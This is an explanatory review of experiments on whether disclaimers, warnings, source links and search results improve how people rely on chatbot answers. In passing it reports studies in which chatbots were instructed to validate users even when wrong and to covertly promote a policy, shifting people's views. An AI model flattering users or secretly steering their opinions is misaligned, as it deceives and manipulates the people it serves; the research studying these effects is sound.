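A warning can reduce overreliance by making people ignore more advice, both good and bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, designed an experiment to distinguish this effect from a real improvement. They recruited 400 people, who answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly made good or bad, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another group saw advice with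 uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw advice that implied an answer without stating it.

The results for the LSAT questions, counting only cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer, were:

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed correct advice | 66% | 71% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.17 | 1.62 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed correct and wrong advice equally often. With the disclaimer, the ratio rose (p = 0.04), which suggests that people became better at choosing which advice to follow. If the disclaimer had only made everyone a quarter less likely to follow any advice, the rates would have fallen to about 50% and 42%, which would have reduced overreliance but left the ratio unchanged. Highlighting and implied answers also reduced overreliance on these questions, but neither improved the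 ratio significantly.

The disclaimer had no such clear benefit for the bean jars. Under the strictest definition of following advice, which required moving almost all the way to the suggested number, people who saw the disclaimer followed bad advice less often (21% against 32%). They also seemed to follow good advice less often (39% against 47%), although that difference could be due to chance. The ratio did not improve significantly under any definition.

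Blanchard and colleagues read this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That seems a little harsh, because the disclaimer did change behaviour on the LSAT questions. But the favourable result comes from only two questions and is one of many comparisons, so a p-value of 0.04 is modest support. The disclaimer also did not measurably raise the number of questions people finally got right. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult other sources, so people who took the disclaimer's advice to verify could only reread the question and think again.

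### Intentions, trust and influence

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, studied people's intentions to check a chatbot's answers. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering two everyday questions, one about a service or travel decision and one about sleep. Half the participants also saw, under each answer, generic source labels and a note that the answer might be incomplete and that they should consult authoritative sources.

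The cues raised people's stated intention to verify from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale, but did not detectably change their intention to rely on the answers. When the survey offered an optional panel of source information, 42% of the people who had seen the cues opened it, compared with 27% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, this result was compatible with no effect. Opening the panel also does not show that someone checked a claim. Yu and colleagues tested the labels and the note together, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the warning alone.

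Larger experiments have found that a message can lower trust in a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Labels warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" reduced trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the label and the kind of trust. The labels did not significantly reduce people's belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

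The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as their trust in the chatbot's performance (0.11), though only the fall in trust was statistically significant. Their willingness to make amends hardly changed, which is better evidence for the title. The experiment also concerns flattery rather than factual error, and people can't look up whether they owe a friend an apology the way they can look up when the Eiffel Tower opened.

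*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards explaining the risks of using language models for health information. Among the 500 participants, the cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations more than the disclaimer did, but people who saw them felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. Every comparison was with people who saw the disclaimer, so the experiment could not measure the disclaimer's own effect.

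Lower trust is not always an advantage. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did worse on questions where the chatbot was wrong, but better where it was right. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if trust mainly determines how often people agree with a chatbot, whether it is right or wrong.

Some disclosures do reduce a chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about a policy it was secretly instructed to promote. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, the shift was 6.3 points. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, but the instructions revealed that it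 had been told to promote the policy. For people who already know that chatbots make mistakes, a general warning about errors is more like the label than the instructions.

### Help with checking a particular answer

Unlike a general warning, search results and sources give readers something to compare an answer with. The 2025 follow-up by Nahar and colleagues tested this with 560 people and the same three types of answer as the 2024 experiment. One group saw three Google results beside each answer, another had to run a search, and the control group saw only the answer. Their average accuracy ratings were:

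| Answer type | No search results | Results supplied | Participants searched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Genuine answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered ratings of hallucinations and, unlike the 2024 warning, also raised ratings of genuine answers. On average, people who had search results still rated minor hallucinations above the midpoint of the scale, although about nine in ten of those results contained the correct answer.

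The experiment probably overstates how much a search button would help in practice, since the researchers required one group to search and showed the other group results directly. Participants also rated the model lower when they had search results, so a company that makes errors easier to catch may make its product less popular, at least at first.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested source links that people could ignore. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with a model's answer. When the answer had no explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with correct ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Explanations without sources raised agreement to 82.8% for wrong answers and 78.2% for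 correct ones.

Sources helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, while explanations mostly made answers more convincing. But people clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time, and more than two-thirds still accepted the wrong answers, partly because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided.

More detailed evidence does not guarantee better decisions either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that takes a language model's answers about research papers and matches individual claims to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but did not rely on the model significantly less. Under time pressure, several participants made few edits to the model's answers, which may have hidden a difference in reliance.

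Another approach is to tell people where a system tends to go wrong. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three tasks. Blanchard and colleagues, who cite the study, consider this approach more promising than a general warning but note that there is still little evidence.

### Why the results differ from those of 2024

One explanation is that warnings do affect decisions, but too little for these experiments to detect. The 2024 warning had only a modest effect even on accuracy ratings, and some people whose ratings changed would presumably have made the same decision anyway. Kiyak and colleagues could not have detected an effect that small, and Spearing and colleagues might well have missed it.

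The tasks also differed in whether readers could find an error by thinking harder. Warnings helped with conspicuous falsehoods about a historical figure, which many people can recognise without looking anything up, and with LSAT arguments, which readers can judge from the text alone. The medical cases, by contrast, contained no error to find, and a reader without a background in economics would struggle to refute a fluent article about taxes. This pattern fits the 2024 finding that the warning helped more with major hallucinations than with minor ones. But the studies differ in many other ways, and no experiment has varied task difficulty while measuring decisions with and without a warning.

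The timing of the warning may also matter. In the 2024 study, the warning appeared beside each short answer while people rated it. Spearing and colleagues put their warning after a 529-word article, when readers had already absorbed its arguments, and then had readers solve a puzzle before answering any questions.

The warning did not detectably lower participants' accuracy ratings of genuine answers. This is some evidence against a more sceptical reading, that accuracy ratings are easy to shift and warned participants marked answers down because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to find false information. Participants doing only that would have marked down genuine answers too.

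### Replications and field studies

No direct replication of the 2024 experiment appears to have been published as of December 2026. In the closest study, the 2025 follow-up, the control group could again partly tell the three types of answer apart. That study had no warning condition, so the evidence for the warning's effect still comes from a single experiment.

Evidence from everyday use is also scarce. In Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues' *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 frequent chatbot users spent two weeks using a browser tool that flagged possible problems in particular answers, including hallucinations and overconfidence. Nearly all reported being more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily lead to noticeable changes in behaviour. The tool used a second language model to decide which answers to flag, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a notice that appears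 under every answer.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations show what users type next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. If a user checks a date in an encyclopaedia without mentioning it, for example, the chat does not record the check. A chatbot's maker could learn more by hiding its general warning from a random selection of users and comparing how often the two groups open sources or question an answer, but no such field experiment appears to have been published.
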